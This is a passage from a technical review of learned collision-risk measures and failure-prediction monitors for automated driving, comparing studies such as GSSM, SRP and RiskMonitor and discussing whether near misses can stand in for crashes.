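Jiao and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to individual scores by comparing the network's output with its output for typical encounters, and counted how often each input ranked in the top three. In conflicts with a vehicle in the next lane, the direction of the other road user ranked there most often. In crossing and turning conflicts, it was the motion over the last 0.5 to 1.5 s, followed by direction and relative speed. A longer history of about 2.5 s was more useful for recognizing that an encounter was safe. On wet roads, the road surface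 and the direction ranked in the top three most often.

These rankings describe what the network computes, and Jiao and colleagues warn that the rankings do not establish causes. If relative speed ranks high in a conflict, that does not mean a lower relative speed would have made the conflict safer. The rankings do agree with the geometry of the junction example, where the direction of approach distinguishes the collision from the miss.

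Training on more kinds of encounter did not always help. Adding German lane changes to the SHRP 2 driving data steadily improved the detection of lane-change and merging conflicts. Adding interactions at American junctions, recorded by a fleet of automated vehicles, improved the detection of crossing and pedestrian conflicts at first, but accuracy fell as more were added, and 10% of the junction data worked best. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the small share of crossings in the test set and to the extra data shifting the network away from what it had learned. The first cannot be the reason, because they measured the drop on crossing and pedestrian events alone. Differences between the sensors seem a more likely cause. Jiao and colleagues also chose the 10% using the test events, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

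### From German motorways to American roads

GSSM had the highest overall PR-AUC even though it was tested in a different country from the one it was trained in. It was trained on lane changes that drones filmed on German motorways in 2018, and tested on events that radar in American cars recorded between 2010 and 2013.

Jiao and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this in their 2024 paper. They trained their unified metric, the forerunner of GSSM, on the German lane changes and applied it to the 100-Car Study, which took place in the United States in the early 2000s. They reconstructed 180 of the study's events and selected 66 near-crashes that began calmly, of which 47 involved the vehicle ahead, 17 the vehicle behind and 2 a vehicle in the next lane. They counted a warning as correct if it came in the last 3 s before the closest approach, and as a false alarm if it came in the first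 3 s of the recording.

| Measure | Warning threshold | Near-crashes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified metric | Intensity above 17 | 63 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| TTC | Below 4.2 s | 62 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Required deceleration | Above 0.45 m/s² | 61 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Gap as a share of stopping distance | Below 0.52 | 38 of 66 | 17 of 66 |

The learned metric showed no obvious loss in performance when applied across the Atlantic from its training data, but it had no overall advantage over TTC. It caught one more near-crash, raised three more false alarms, and had a later median warning. Jiao and colleagues set every threshold on the same 66 events they used for testing, so all four rows somewhat overstate performance.

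Lu and colleagues got a very different result for TTC on the 100-Car Study, where their threshold of 4.5 s also triggered in most of the lower-risk events. The threshold here was nearly the same, but the safe examples were calm stretches of driving without braking above 1.5 m/s², whereas Lu and colleagues had to separate serious near misses from milder ones. TTC distinguishes conflicts from calm following well but is poor at ranking conflicts by severity.

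One event shows how a learned metric can miss danger. Another vehicle merged into the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle's driver braked to avoid it. Required deceleration triggered a warning, but TTC never fell below 10.6 s. The unified metric also stayed low, because the ego vehicle's braking was one of its inputs and made the situation look normal.

Jiao and colleagues then applied the thresholds to 13,364 lane changes in Germany. Two-dimensional TTC flagged 85 conflicts and the unified metric flagged 732, with only 67 in common. They present the difference as evidence that the unified metric covers more kinds of conflict. But nobody labeled these lane changes, so the extra 665 could be false alarms or real dangers that TTC missed. An intensity of 17 means a spacing smaller than 96% of normal ones in the same context, so a well-fitted metric will flag about 4% of ordinary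 moments even if everyone is driving safely.

Li and colleagues, who train on comparisons between moments, also report strong results on data unlike their training data. One version of their method learns how to weight several surrogate measures, with the constraint that a more alarming value can only raise the estimated risk. This version had the highest warning precision on the 100-Car Study.

### Real crashes from China

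Both of these tests used mostly near-crashes. Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used 658 reconstructed crashes between passenger vehicles to test evasive acceleration, the smallest relative acceleration that would prevent a collision. They compared these crashes with about 44,000 potential conflicts from five datasets of ordinary traffic in Germany, China and the United States, which covered motorways and junctions and included pedestrians and cyclists.

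The examples were the most dangerous moment of each conflict and every tenth of a second from 1.5 s to 0.1 s before impact in each crash. Evasive acceleration had a ROC-AUC of 0.934 and a PR-AUC of 0.901. The other measures, including TTC, required deceleration, two-dimensional TTC and anticipated collision time, had ROC-AUCs from 0.458 to 0.865 and PR-AUCs from 0.204 to 0.812. About 18% of the examples were crash moments, so random guessing would have a PR-AUC of about 0.18, close to that of the weakest measure.

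Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a threshold carries over. They set each measure's threshold at a high percentile of its values in ordinary conflicts, for example the value that only one conflict in 200 exceeds, and then replayed the crashes. At that setting, evasive acceleration gave warnings 120% to 267% earlier than the measures based on TTC. This method is closer to what a carmaker would have to do than tuning on the test events, because crashes are much rarer than ordinary traffic.

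The crashes all came from one database and the conflicts from others, so differences in how the paths were recorded or reconstructed could have improved or worsened the results for any of the measures. The comparison did not include GSSM, and the SHRP 2 test did not include evasive acceleration, so it is still unknown which of the two carries over better.

### FutureRisk, from one simulated collection to another

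Luo and colleagues trained a risk measure, FutureRisk, on DeepAccident, a set of staged collisions and near misses, and applied it without changes to Bench2Drive. FutureRisk combines the required safety time, which a network can halve or double, with a learned estimate of when a collision or hard evasive maneuver will occur. Both datasets come from the simulator CARLA, so the test changed the scenarios but kept largely the same vehicle physics and perfect sensing.

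| Measure | DeepAccident, ROC-AUC | DeepAccident, PR-AUC | Bench2Drive, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.490 | 0.827 |
| FutureRisk with the required time from physics alone | 0.731 | 0.442 | 0.799 |
| Two-dimensional TTC with constant speed and turning rate | 0.685 | 0.425 | Not reported |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.667 | 0.303 | Not reported |
| Learned grouping of TTC and maneuver sequences | 0.662 | 0.452 | 0.990 (circular) |
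| GSSM, without retraining | 0.567 | 0.226 | 0.817 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | 0.529 | 0.199 | 0.662 |

FutureRisk did best on DeepAccident, where about 20% of the examples contain a collision and random guessing would score a PR-AUC of about 0.20. Its lead nearly vanished on Bench2Drive, where GSSM, which was not trained on simulated driving, came within 0.01. GSSM's score rose from 0.567 on DeepAccident to 0.817 on Bench2Drive. The model was identical in both tests, so the increase came from the difference between the datasets. DeepAccident probably contains many safe examples staged to look dangerous until the last moment, while ordinary Bench2Drive clips are easier to tell from crashes.

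The Bench2Drive column needs care because that collection has no collision labels of its own, so Luo and colleagues created them by checking whether the recorded outlines of two road users overlap. The learned grouping takes TTC as an input, which makes its 0.990 circular, and they mark it as such. They do not mark their own score, FutureRisk's 0.827, although its training target comes from the same overlap check. That score therefore partly measures how well the network reproduces, on new clips, the quantity it was trained to reproduce. For this reason, they base their claim about agreement with collisions on DeepAccident.

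FutureRisk also gives no warning, because it scores a 4-second stretch of driving afterwards. It uses the paths that everyone actually took, so the collision itself is in the input. This would disqualify it as a forecast under Shevtekar and colleagues' standard for label leakage, but Luo and colleagues built it to compare drives after the event. A ROC-AUC of 0.793 is modest even for that purpose, because the input shows whether the vehicles came together.

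The score is meant to rank drives that did not end in a collision. Luo and colleagues compared it with the hardest braking or swerving in each drive. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.28 on DeepAccident and 0.44 on Bench2Drive. RSS, a fixed formula, did better on DeepAccident (0.36) and worse on Bench2Drive (0.30). In another test, they took a collision from DeepAccident and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, by up to 6 m. The two outlines stopped overlapping at a shift of about 2.15 m. The score changed smoothly, as they wanted, but by no more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very little for the difference between a crash and a wide miss.

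They also used FutureRisk to rank four driving policies on up to 15 clips of one kind of scenario. Its ranking matched the ranking by collision rate for the two safest policies but reversed the other two. The reversal came almost entirely from one clip, in which the policy that avoided contact within the 4 seconds scored 0.975 and the policy that crashed scored 0.962. The higher score is reasonable because the car that avoided contact was 3.4 m from the other vehicle and still closing when the clip ended. However, a ranking that one clip can change is not a reliable basis for choosing a policy.

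### Other drivers

None of these tests reports results for individual drivers. The overall GSSM result covers new drivers, since the model was trained on German drivers and tested on American ones. The results by type of encounter may include drivers who were also in the training data, because that version of the model was trained on safe driving from the same study used to test it.

Drivers differ enough to affect how early a warning must come. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) models how drivers respond to cut-ins, rear-end conflicts and risky lane changes. Drivers braked and steered harder as situations became more urgent, but some consistently responded much more strongly than others. If the ego vehicle is closing on another at 20 m/s, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a TTC of at least 2.25 s, while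 one who reacts as quickly but brakes at 4 m/s² needs 3.5 s. A warning at 3 s is early enough for the first driver but too late for the second.

These differences also affect the labels. An event counts as a near-crash only if it involves a rapid evasive maneuver, so the same situation can be labeled a near-crash when one driver brakes hard and normal driving when another slows gently. A model trained on one group's near-crashes therefore partly learns that group's braking style. Jiao and colleagues (2024) also cite experiments in which drivers differed in the TTC they considered critical.

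All the drivers in the SHRP 2 and 100-Car tests were human, and an automated car may differ from them more than they differ from one another. If an automated car can respond quickly and brake hard, RSS allows it to follow at 19 m when both vehicles travel at 30 m/s. A measure trained on human spacing could classify that gap as abnormally small for the whole journey. It could also miss the danger when an automated car keeps an ordinary distance from a vehicle its software has failed to detect.

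## Predicting the crashes of automated driving systems

Driving software, unlike a human driver, computes a plan that a monitor can read before the software acts. The monitor can therefore use the policy's visible state, which consists of its planned path and navigation command and the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration. A developer can also give the monitor the policy's internal representation, but researchers disagree about whether that helps to predict when a policy is about to fail, once the monitor already has the visible state.

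### Learning from takeovers

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to predict whether a camera-based driving model would fail within the next 2 seconds. They counted a failure whenever the model's speed or steering angle differed from a recorded human driver's by more than a set threshold. They split about 150,000 sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one for testing. A driving model makes fewer errors on the data it learned from, so a predictor trained on the same data would have underestimated how often the model fails. They did not claim that their predictor would work for other driving models.

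*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2020) used real failures from three months of BMW test drives. These were disengagements, in which the automation switched itself off or the safety driver took over. The study treated the car as a black box and used only its state data and the number of objects it had detected, from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The network predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy, two seconds earlier than comparable methods.

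A follow-up, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (2022), averaged the failure probabilities from a state model and a camera model. The camera model recognized difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. The state model detected sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. On 14 hours of automated driving, the combined models predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a 20% false-alarm rate.

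*AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, reports around 2,500 driver interventions. Over 14 hours of data, that would be one every 20 seconds, so the data probably consisted of short sequences rather than continuous driving. For example, 2,500 ten-second sequences before an intervention and as many uneventful ones would add up to 13.9 hours. The accuracy figure therefore probably comes from a test in which about half the sequences ended in an intervention. In ordinary driving, a monitor that checked every ten-second stretch and had a false-alarm rate of 20% would raise about 72 false alarms an hour.

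A takeover is also much less serious than a crash. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study of developers' reports up to January 2017 that found one accident per 178 disengagements. At that ratio, an accident would follow only about 0.6% of the warnings from a perfect takeover predictor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that imperfect supervision also adds false positives and false negatives to the data, because a safety driver may take over needlessly or fail to take over when necessary.

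The driver's reaction can also leak into the data used for prediction. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 308 disengagements that came within three seconds after a car began closing on the vehicle ahead. The driver braked in 209 of them, and the car's recorded state would show that braking. In another 54, the driver's only input came more than two seconds earlier, so removing the last two seconds of data would not always remove the reaction. A forecast seven seconds ahead avoids most of this problem.

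### The audit of VAD

Advani and colleagues tested whether internal access helps. They ran VAD, a planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds, on the recorded drives in nuScenes. One monitor received VAD's visible state as 24 numbers: nine for the ego vehicle's motion, three for the command and twelve for the coordinates of the path's six points. Another received the 512 numbers of VAD's internal planning representation, and a third received both. All three were small neural networks of the same design, trained on one set of scenes and tested on another.

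They repeated the comparison for six definitions of failure. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

| Failure | Internal representation | Visible state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error above 2 m, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Average path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° from the human driver's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
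| Planned path within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal representation predicts every kind of failure better than chance, but adding it to the visible state produced no statistically clear gain. In four of the five rows with all three scores, the combined monitor did slightly worse than the visible state alone, perhaps because 512 extra inputs give a small network more noise to fit. Advani and colleagues also trained a second model on the internal representation to predict the visible-state monitor's remaining errors, but this did not help. They found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, software that draws a map of the lanes from camera images. A monitor that used only the finished map scored 0.825 for large map errors, against 0.780 for one that used the internal representation.

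For predicting path error or collision, the ego vehicle's motion and the command together scored 0.753, and the planned path and the command scored 0.815, both below the internal representation's 0.844. Combining motion, command and path, all parts of the visible state, raised the score to 0.900. This makes sense because a plan to cover 30 m in three seconds is routine at 10 m/s but implies hard braking at 15 m/s. Comparing the internal representation with only one of the weaker baselines would have made internal access look valuable.

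A score for how unusual a scene was for the network did about as well as chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.500 for features of the front-camera image and 0.526 for VAD's view of the scene from above.

### Path error is not a collision

The visible state scored highest, at 0.924, on path error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. If VAD plans to drive 10% faster than the human did, at 20 m/s the six planned points are off by 1 to 6 m, or 3.5 m on average, which counts as a failure. At 5 m/s the average error is 0.9 m, which does not. A monitor can therefore score well from speed alone, even if neither plan would cause a collision. Most of the disagreement was in speed. After three seconds, 79% of the plans were more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human driver, while 32% were more than 1 m to the side.

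Path error can even be lower in drives that end in a collision. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tested a driving model called VaVAM in closed loop and found that its plans were a median of 1.2 m from the human path in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that it completed. Adjustments that moved the plans by only centimeters raised VaVAM's closed-loop score by 16.5 points.

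Advani and colleagues score collisions only in combination with path error, and the three-second horizon may miss many collisions. In *Hidden Hazards*, which tests a different planner over a longer horizon, 16.1% of the plans made with undamaged camera images hit something. The first contact came after more than three seconds in 96% of those cases, at a median of 4.5 s. If VAD errs in the same way, its three-second plans would end before most of their collisions.

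Advani and colleagues point out another problem with the heading scores. Large heading errors are rare when the car drives straight and common when it turns, so the command alone reaches 0.795. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 moments are straight driving with a failure rate of 2%, and 100 are turns with a failure rate of 50%. A monitor that only distinguishes turns from straight driving would have a ROC-AUC of 0.84, even though it could not tell which turns would fail. On VAD's sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance on heading, and the best score for sideways error was about 0.70.

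The last two rows of the table cover events closer to danger. VAD's path came within 1 m of a road user in 12.8% of moments, and both monitors predicted this poorly, with a PR-AUC of about 0.23 against 0.13 for random guessing. The visible state in this audit omits the positions of other road users, and so their distance, which every measure from TTC onward relies on. The visible state was clearly informative about contact with the road boundary, with a PR-AUC of 0.45 against 0.15 for guessing. VAD never drove the car in these tests, so Advani and colleagues describe even these results as proxies for closed-loop safety.

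### SRP and failures in closed loop

Liang and colleagues report results that seem to favor internal access. They ran three policies (DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD) on the Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, recorded each policy's collisions and rule violations, and trained a monitor called the Structured Representation Probe (SRP) to predict them up to 2 seconds ahead. They trained the probe on 132 routes, chose its settings on another 44, and tested it on 44 more.

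These policies represent a scene as a set of vectors for the other road users, the ego vehicle and parts of the road. SRP gives each vector a danger score ℓ, using one set of weights for each of the three groups, and combines the scores with

combined score = ln(average of e^ℓ).

Suppose 99 vectors score −3 and one, for a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path, scores 3. Their plain average is −2.9, or a risk of 5%, so the dangerous car barely affects the result. The formula gives −1.4, or a risk of 20%. Using only the largest score would give 95%, but the monitor would then react to any single faulty vector.

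On DriveTransformer, SRP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for Temporal Consistency, a monitor that measures how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed. The table shows results for all three policies. The alarm thresholds were fixed in advance on the routes used for choosing settings, and missed events count as zero warning time.

| Policy | Monitor | ROC-AUC | False-alarm rate by frame | Dangerous frames caught | Events caught | Mean warning time |
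|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal Consistency | 0.715 | 4.3% | 12.6% | 60.1% | 0.71 s |
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 5.2% | 25.6% | 43.7% | 0.62 s |
| UniAD | Temporal Consistency | 0.751 | 4.8% | 17.3% | 55.7% | 0.73 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 5.7% | 45.1% | 76.5% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Temporal Consistency | 0.810 | 4.4% | 24.5% | 69.8% | 1.07 s |
| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 5.8% | 63.9% | 81.2% | 1.40 s |

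SRP was better on UniAD and VAD but raised slightly more false alarms. On DriveTransformer, it flagged twice as many dangerous frames as Temporal Consistency but caught only 43.7% of the events, while Temporal Consistency caught 60.1%.

This reversal comes partly from counting by event, where an alarm in any one of the 40 frames before a failure counts as catching it. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would catch 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, of the events. Real alarms come in runs, so they catch fewer events by chance, but still some. One of the other monitors had a ROC-AUC of 0.52 on UniAD, barely better than guessing, and still caught 49% of the events at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Temporal Consistency probably raised short, scattered alarms on DriveTransformer, which caught more events but covered fewer dangerous frames. Requiring an alarm to last half a second, as Jiao and colleagues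 did, would have made the event figures more informative.

Two monitors with the same 5% false-alarm rate can raise very different numbers of alarms. At 20 frames a second, that rate gives 60 false-alarm frames for each minute of safe driving, which could be three one-second alarms or 60 separate single-frame alarms.

### What the two papers leave open

Much of SRP's lead depends on how the monitors were trained. Temporal Consistency is a fixed score, while SRP learned from recorded failures. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features behind Temporal Consistency, the ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer rose from 0.715 to 0.791, cutting SRP's lead from 0.12 to 0.04. SRP was also trained to distinguish collisions with moving road users, collisions with fixed objects and rule violations. Without that extra supervision, its ROC-AUC was 0.793, about the same as the simple classifier's.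 The gap was larger on the other two policies, at 0.12 for UniAD and 0.06 for VAD.

The vectors describing the ego vehicle were the most useful part of the internal representation. Retraining SRP without them lowered the share of DriveTransformer's events caught from 49.7% to 31.0%, at thresholds chosen on the test routes, while removing the vectors for other road users or the road made little difference. The ego vectors alone gave as much warning time as the full set. They encode the policy's own motion and planning state, which a monitor can also largely read from the speed and the planned path. This fits Advani and colleagues' finding but doesn't prove that the visible state would have done as well here.

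Liang and colleagues compared SRP with changes in the plan and with two monitors that use the predicted movements of other road users. They did not compare it with speed and distance, TTC, or the current path together with the ego vehicle's state, so their results don't show whether SRP outperforms these signals. Advani and colleagues tested the strong visible baseline, but not on closed-loop failures. Both papers include VAD, so a researcher could train the 24-number monitor on VAD's recorded Bench2Drive failures, with the same supervision as SRP, and compare the two. Adding the gap and closing speed to the nearest road user would make the baseline stronger.

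SRP carried over to new routes when Liang and colleagues ran the unchanged policies and probes on a newer set of 220 Bench2Drive routes and on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark.

| Policy | Original test routes, ROC-AUC | New Bench2Drive routes, ROC-AUC | Other benchmark, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.829 |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.923 | 0.878 |

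With the old thresholds, the probes caught 69% to 72% of the events on the new Bench2Drive routes and 50% to 68% on the other benchmark, with false-alarm rates between 2.7% and 6.4%. These results are respectable, but the 20 routes provide at most 20 events per policy. Liang and colleagues give no results for Temporal Consistency on the new routes, so it is unknown whether the internal representation carries over better than the visible state. They also tested each probe only on the policy it was trained on.

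### RiskMonitor and the rate of false alarms

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RiskMonitor for four planners on nuScenes. They counted a plan as a collision if its path came within 1 m of a road user in the recording. By that definition, 7.4% to 8.1% of the plans collided.

One version of RiskMonitor takes as input only the planner's internal representation of its plan and of the other road users' motion. The other also takes the distances between the planned path and the path the planner predicts for each road user. Xiong and colleagues compared both with a simple rule that adds up the overlaps between the planned path, including its safety margin, and the predicted positions. The table gives each method's PR-AUC, where random guessing would score about 0.08, and the share of collision episodes it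 caught with one false alarm every two minutes.

| Planner | PR-AUC: plain rule | PR-AUC: internal only | PR-AUC: internal and distances | Caught: plain rule | Caught: internal only | Caught: internal and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.618 | 38.7% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| VAD | 0.379 | 0.402 | 0.510 | 31.3% | 30.6% | 33.6% |
| GenAD | 0.442 | 0.461 | 0.560 | 42.6% | 43.5% | 47.8% |
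| SparseDrive | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.546 | 44.2% | 36.3% | 54.0% |

The internal representation alone did not differ significantly in PR-AUC from a simple rule, and adding the distances to the representation improved its PR-AUC considerably. The rule is precise when there is a predicted overlap, but it gives a score of zero when there is none, and those moments include 39% to 55% of the collisions.

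This comparison shows that visible distances clearly add information to the internal representation. It does not show whether the internal representation adds information to the distances, because Xiong and colleagues did not train a monitor on the distances alone. The result suggests why the monitors in the VAD audit scored so low on clearance. RiskMonitor's better version reached a ROC-AUC of 0.907 on VAD for a similar kind of danger, against about 0.70 for the monitors in the audit. The two labels differ in detail, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but information about where the other road users are seems to matter a great deal.

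A collision episode is a run of colliding plans and can last several seconds. An alarm counts as a detection if it comes at any point from three seconds before the episode starts until it ends, so some detections may have come late. A false alarm is a run of consecutive alarms with no collision episode during it or in the next three seconds. Even with one false alarm every two minutes, the best version missed about half the episodes. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%.

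These plans started a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, whereas the SHRP 2 drivers had about one crash in 570 hours in real traffic. At that crash rate, one false alarm every two minutes would mean about 17,000 false alarms for each crash. Xiong and colleagues say that their results do not show that the monitor is ready for deployment, and that 50 minutes of test driving is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

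### Braking on the alarm

Xiong and colleagues also tested the alarms in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders dangerous scenarios from real recordings. The car braked to a standstill at the first alarm. UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 33.3% with the plain rule, 26.5% with the internal representation alone and 23.7% with the distances added.

The benefit depended on the scenario. With the distances added, collisions with stationary objects fell from 36.6% to 0.6%, and collisions from the side fell from 70.0% to 14.8%. Frontal collisions fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%, since a car that has stopped in the path of an oncoming vehicle can still get hit. The version without the distances did better in these frontal scenarios, at 43.6%. Every scenario was dangerous by design, so a monitor that always braked immediately would not be penalized for false alarms. The test shows that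 the warnings come early enough to be useful, but not how much needless braking they would cause in ordinary traffic.

A monitor that relies on the planner's perception can also miss the objects that the planner misses. In 11% to 21% of the nuScenes collisions, the planner had not detected the object that its path would hit. With UniAD, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better version of RiskMonitor caught 79% of the collisions with objects that UniAD had detected and only 18% of the collisions with objects it had missed. UniAD passes only the objects it is tracking to its later stages, so the monitor had no distances for the objects UniAD missed. On VAD and SparseDrive, the better version caught at least as large a share of the collisions with undetected objects as of those with detected ones. A separate radar that measures distance directly would not depend on the planner's perception,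 which is a good reason to keep a simple TTC check beside any learned monitor.

A monitor that reads a driving policy's internal predictions will give little warning if the policy forms them too late. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a policy's internal representation where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the policies often formed a useful prediction of the critical vehicle too late. Correcting a wrong prediction inside the network usually made the policy's plan safer, so the policies do use these predictions.

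### Why a monitor may not fit another policy

A driving policy's tendencies determine what its speed and acceleration look like before a crash. In *Hidden Hazards*, the planner tends to keep its current speed, and in 99% of the collisions it planned to travel farther than the human driver had. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar failure in driving models that reason about the scene before they plan. The study paired each simulated scene containing an obstacle with an otherwise identical scene without it. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of cases at familiar locations and 65% at new ones. The failure got worse when the model could replan repeatedly as it approached a stationary vehicle. When a planner fails in this way, the ego vehicle's motion looks smooth before the crash.

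Another policy might brake in the middle of a junction whenever it is unsure, causing other cars to hit it from the side. A monitor trained on the policy that never brakes would learn that steady speed is dangerous and braking is safe. On the policy that brakes when unsure, the same weights would give the lowest risk scores to the most dangerous moments. A score based on braking alone could have a ROC-AUC of 0.8 on one policy and 0.2 on the other.

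This kind of reversal has also appeared in indoor robots. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether the scores that navigation software assigns to its possible actions could predict collisions. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.301 to 0.673 depending on the software and the signal. An ROC-AUC of 0.301 is as informative as 0.699 once the signal's sign is reversed, but a developer needs recorded failures from that software to know whether to reverse it. Measured depth and the robot's movement history behaved consistently across programs. For a first contact with an obstacle, depth reached 0.714 to 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.645 for the software's own scores.

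Physical quantities such as gap and closing speed carry over better because contact requires the gap to reach zero whoever is driving. Alarm thresholds carry over less easily because policies differ in when they normally brake. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a policy that habitually starts braking at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 s needs only 2.7 m/s² to avoid contact, but it would set off an alarm with a 2 s threshold every time it approached a queue. For a policy that normally starts braking at 4 s, a TTC of 2.5 s would already be a sign that something had gone wrong, but the same alarm would not yet sound.

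A forecast that assumes constant speed also loses accuracy when a vehicle often turns or changes speed. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) compared such a forecast with a learned model of how two automated vehicles move in a simulator. On a roundabout, the constant-speed forecast missed 29% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 13% of the safe ones, while the learned model missed 7.5% and raised false alarms for 1.1%. The learned model predicted the other vehicle's next action correctly about three times in four. Because it was trained on how these two vehicles behave, it would probably need new training data if either vehicle's software changed.

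Every software update can change a policy's behavior in this way, so a learned monitor needs to be checked against new failures after each one. A research policy that crashes on a large share of its simulated routes produces enough failures within a day or so of testing, but a policy good enough for public roads may take months, and by then its developer may have released another version.

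## Near misses as evidence about crash rates

Driving software good enough for public roads may crash too rarely to test a collision monitor on, and years can pass between crashes at a single junction. Counting near misses would be much quicker, but it is useful only if they predict crashes.

A traffic engineer can use the number of low time-to-collision (TTC) events in a month to estimate how many crashes a junction will have in a year, whereas a warning system uses a low TTC to forecast that two particular cars will collide in the next few seconds. A TTC threshold that works for one purpose may not work for the other. At the Swedish estimate of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts, an alarm at every serious conflict would be wrong 99.999% of the time. But if that ratio held everywhere, a junction with 200,000 serious conflicts a year would average two crashes a year, and a junction with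 50,000 would average one every two years. A TTC of 0.1 s almost always ends in a crash, but such events are hardly more common than crashes, so estimating a crash rate from them would take about as long as counting the crashes themselves.

### The argument for counting near misses

Dividing the number of near misses by the number of near misses per crash gives an estimate of the number of crashes. This assumes that near misses and crashes arise from the same process, that near misses are common enough to count, and that the number of near misses per crash is stable.

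Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, looked for a process common to crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car Study. They considered it almost impossible to test causes directly, so they compared the contributing factors that reviewers had noted in each event, such as drowsiness or an icy road. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor occurred only in crashes. But drivers reacted in 95% of the 760 near-crashes and in only 66% of the 68 crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes.

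Part of this difference arises because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive maneuver. Guo and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because they do not count a driver's reaction as a risk factor. That is reasonable for studying what makes driving dangerous, but it is a serious weakness for estimating crash rates. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard 1,000 times and the driver behind fails to react in 1% of cases, giving 10 crashes and 990 near-crashes. If phone use raises the failure rate to 2%, crashes double to 20, while near-crashes fall by about 1%, to 980.

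*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzén, 2014) found a severe discrepancy in the same data between near-crashes and crashes in which the instrumented car was the striking vehicle. It concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving traffic safety. A likely reason is that the study counted any contact as a crash, including a slow bump in a queue. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) reports that crashes generated by computer from recordings of ordinary driving can also be much milder than real crashes, which distorts estimates of how much a safety system helps.

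*Surrogate Measures of Safety* argues that conflicts are consistent with collisions if they come close enough to being collisions. A stop 30 cm short of a bumper has much more in common with a collision than early braking does. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) supports this. Reviewers rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity, and the study found the high- and moderate-severity ones useful for modeling crash risk, though extreme crashes still need a better surrogate. But keeping only the closest near misses leaves fewer events to count.

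A rate estimated from only a few events is imprecise because of chance. A junction with three crashes in three years could have a true crash rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year, at 95% confidence. Three hundred near misses in the same period would give the near-miss rate to within about 11%. Crash records are also incomplete. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, by Li and colleagues, police reports omit 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes.

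The number of near misses per crash depends on how a study defines a near miss. The 100-Car Study recorded 11 near-crashes per crash. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems to Understand Links* (2020) lists 6,881 near-crashes and 1,877 crashes in SHRP 2, or fewer than four per crash. Peng and colleagues, who counted events with much gentler braking, recorded 3,374 near-crashes and one crash in Wuhan. The ratio from one of these studies therefore doesn't apply to another.

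Even with a fixed definition of a near miss, the ratio between crashes and near misses varies. Guo and colleagues found that the 100-Car ratio changed significantly with traffic density, road alignment and road surface. They found no significant change with the driver's gender or age, the lighting or the weather, though 68 crashes are too few to rule out an effect. Farah and Azevedo (2017) cite a study of signalized junctions in which conflicts explained 70% to 77% of the variation in crashes, but they warn that a stable ratio is difficult to ensure.

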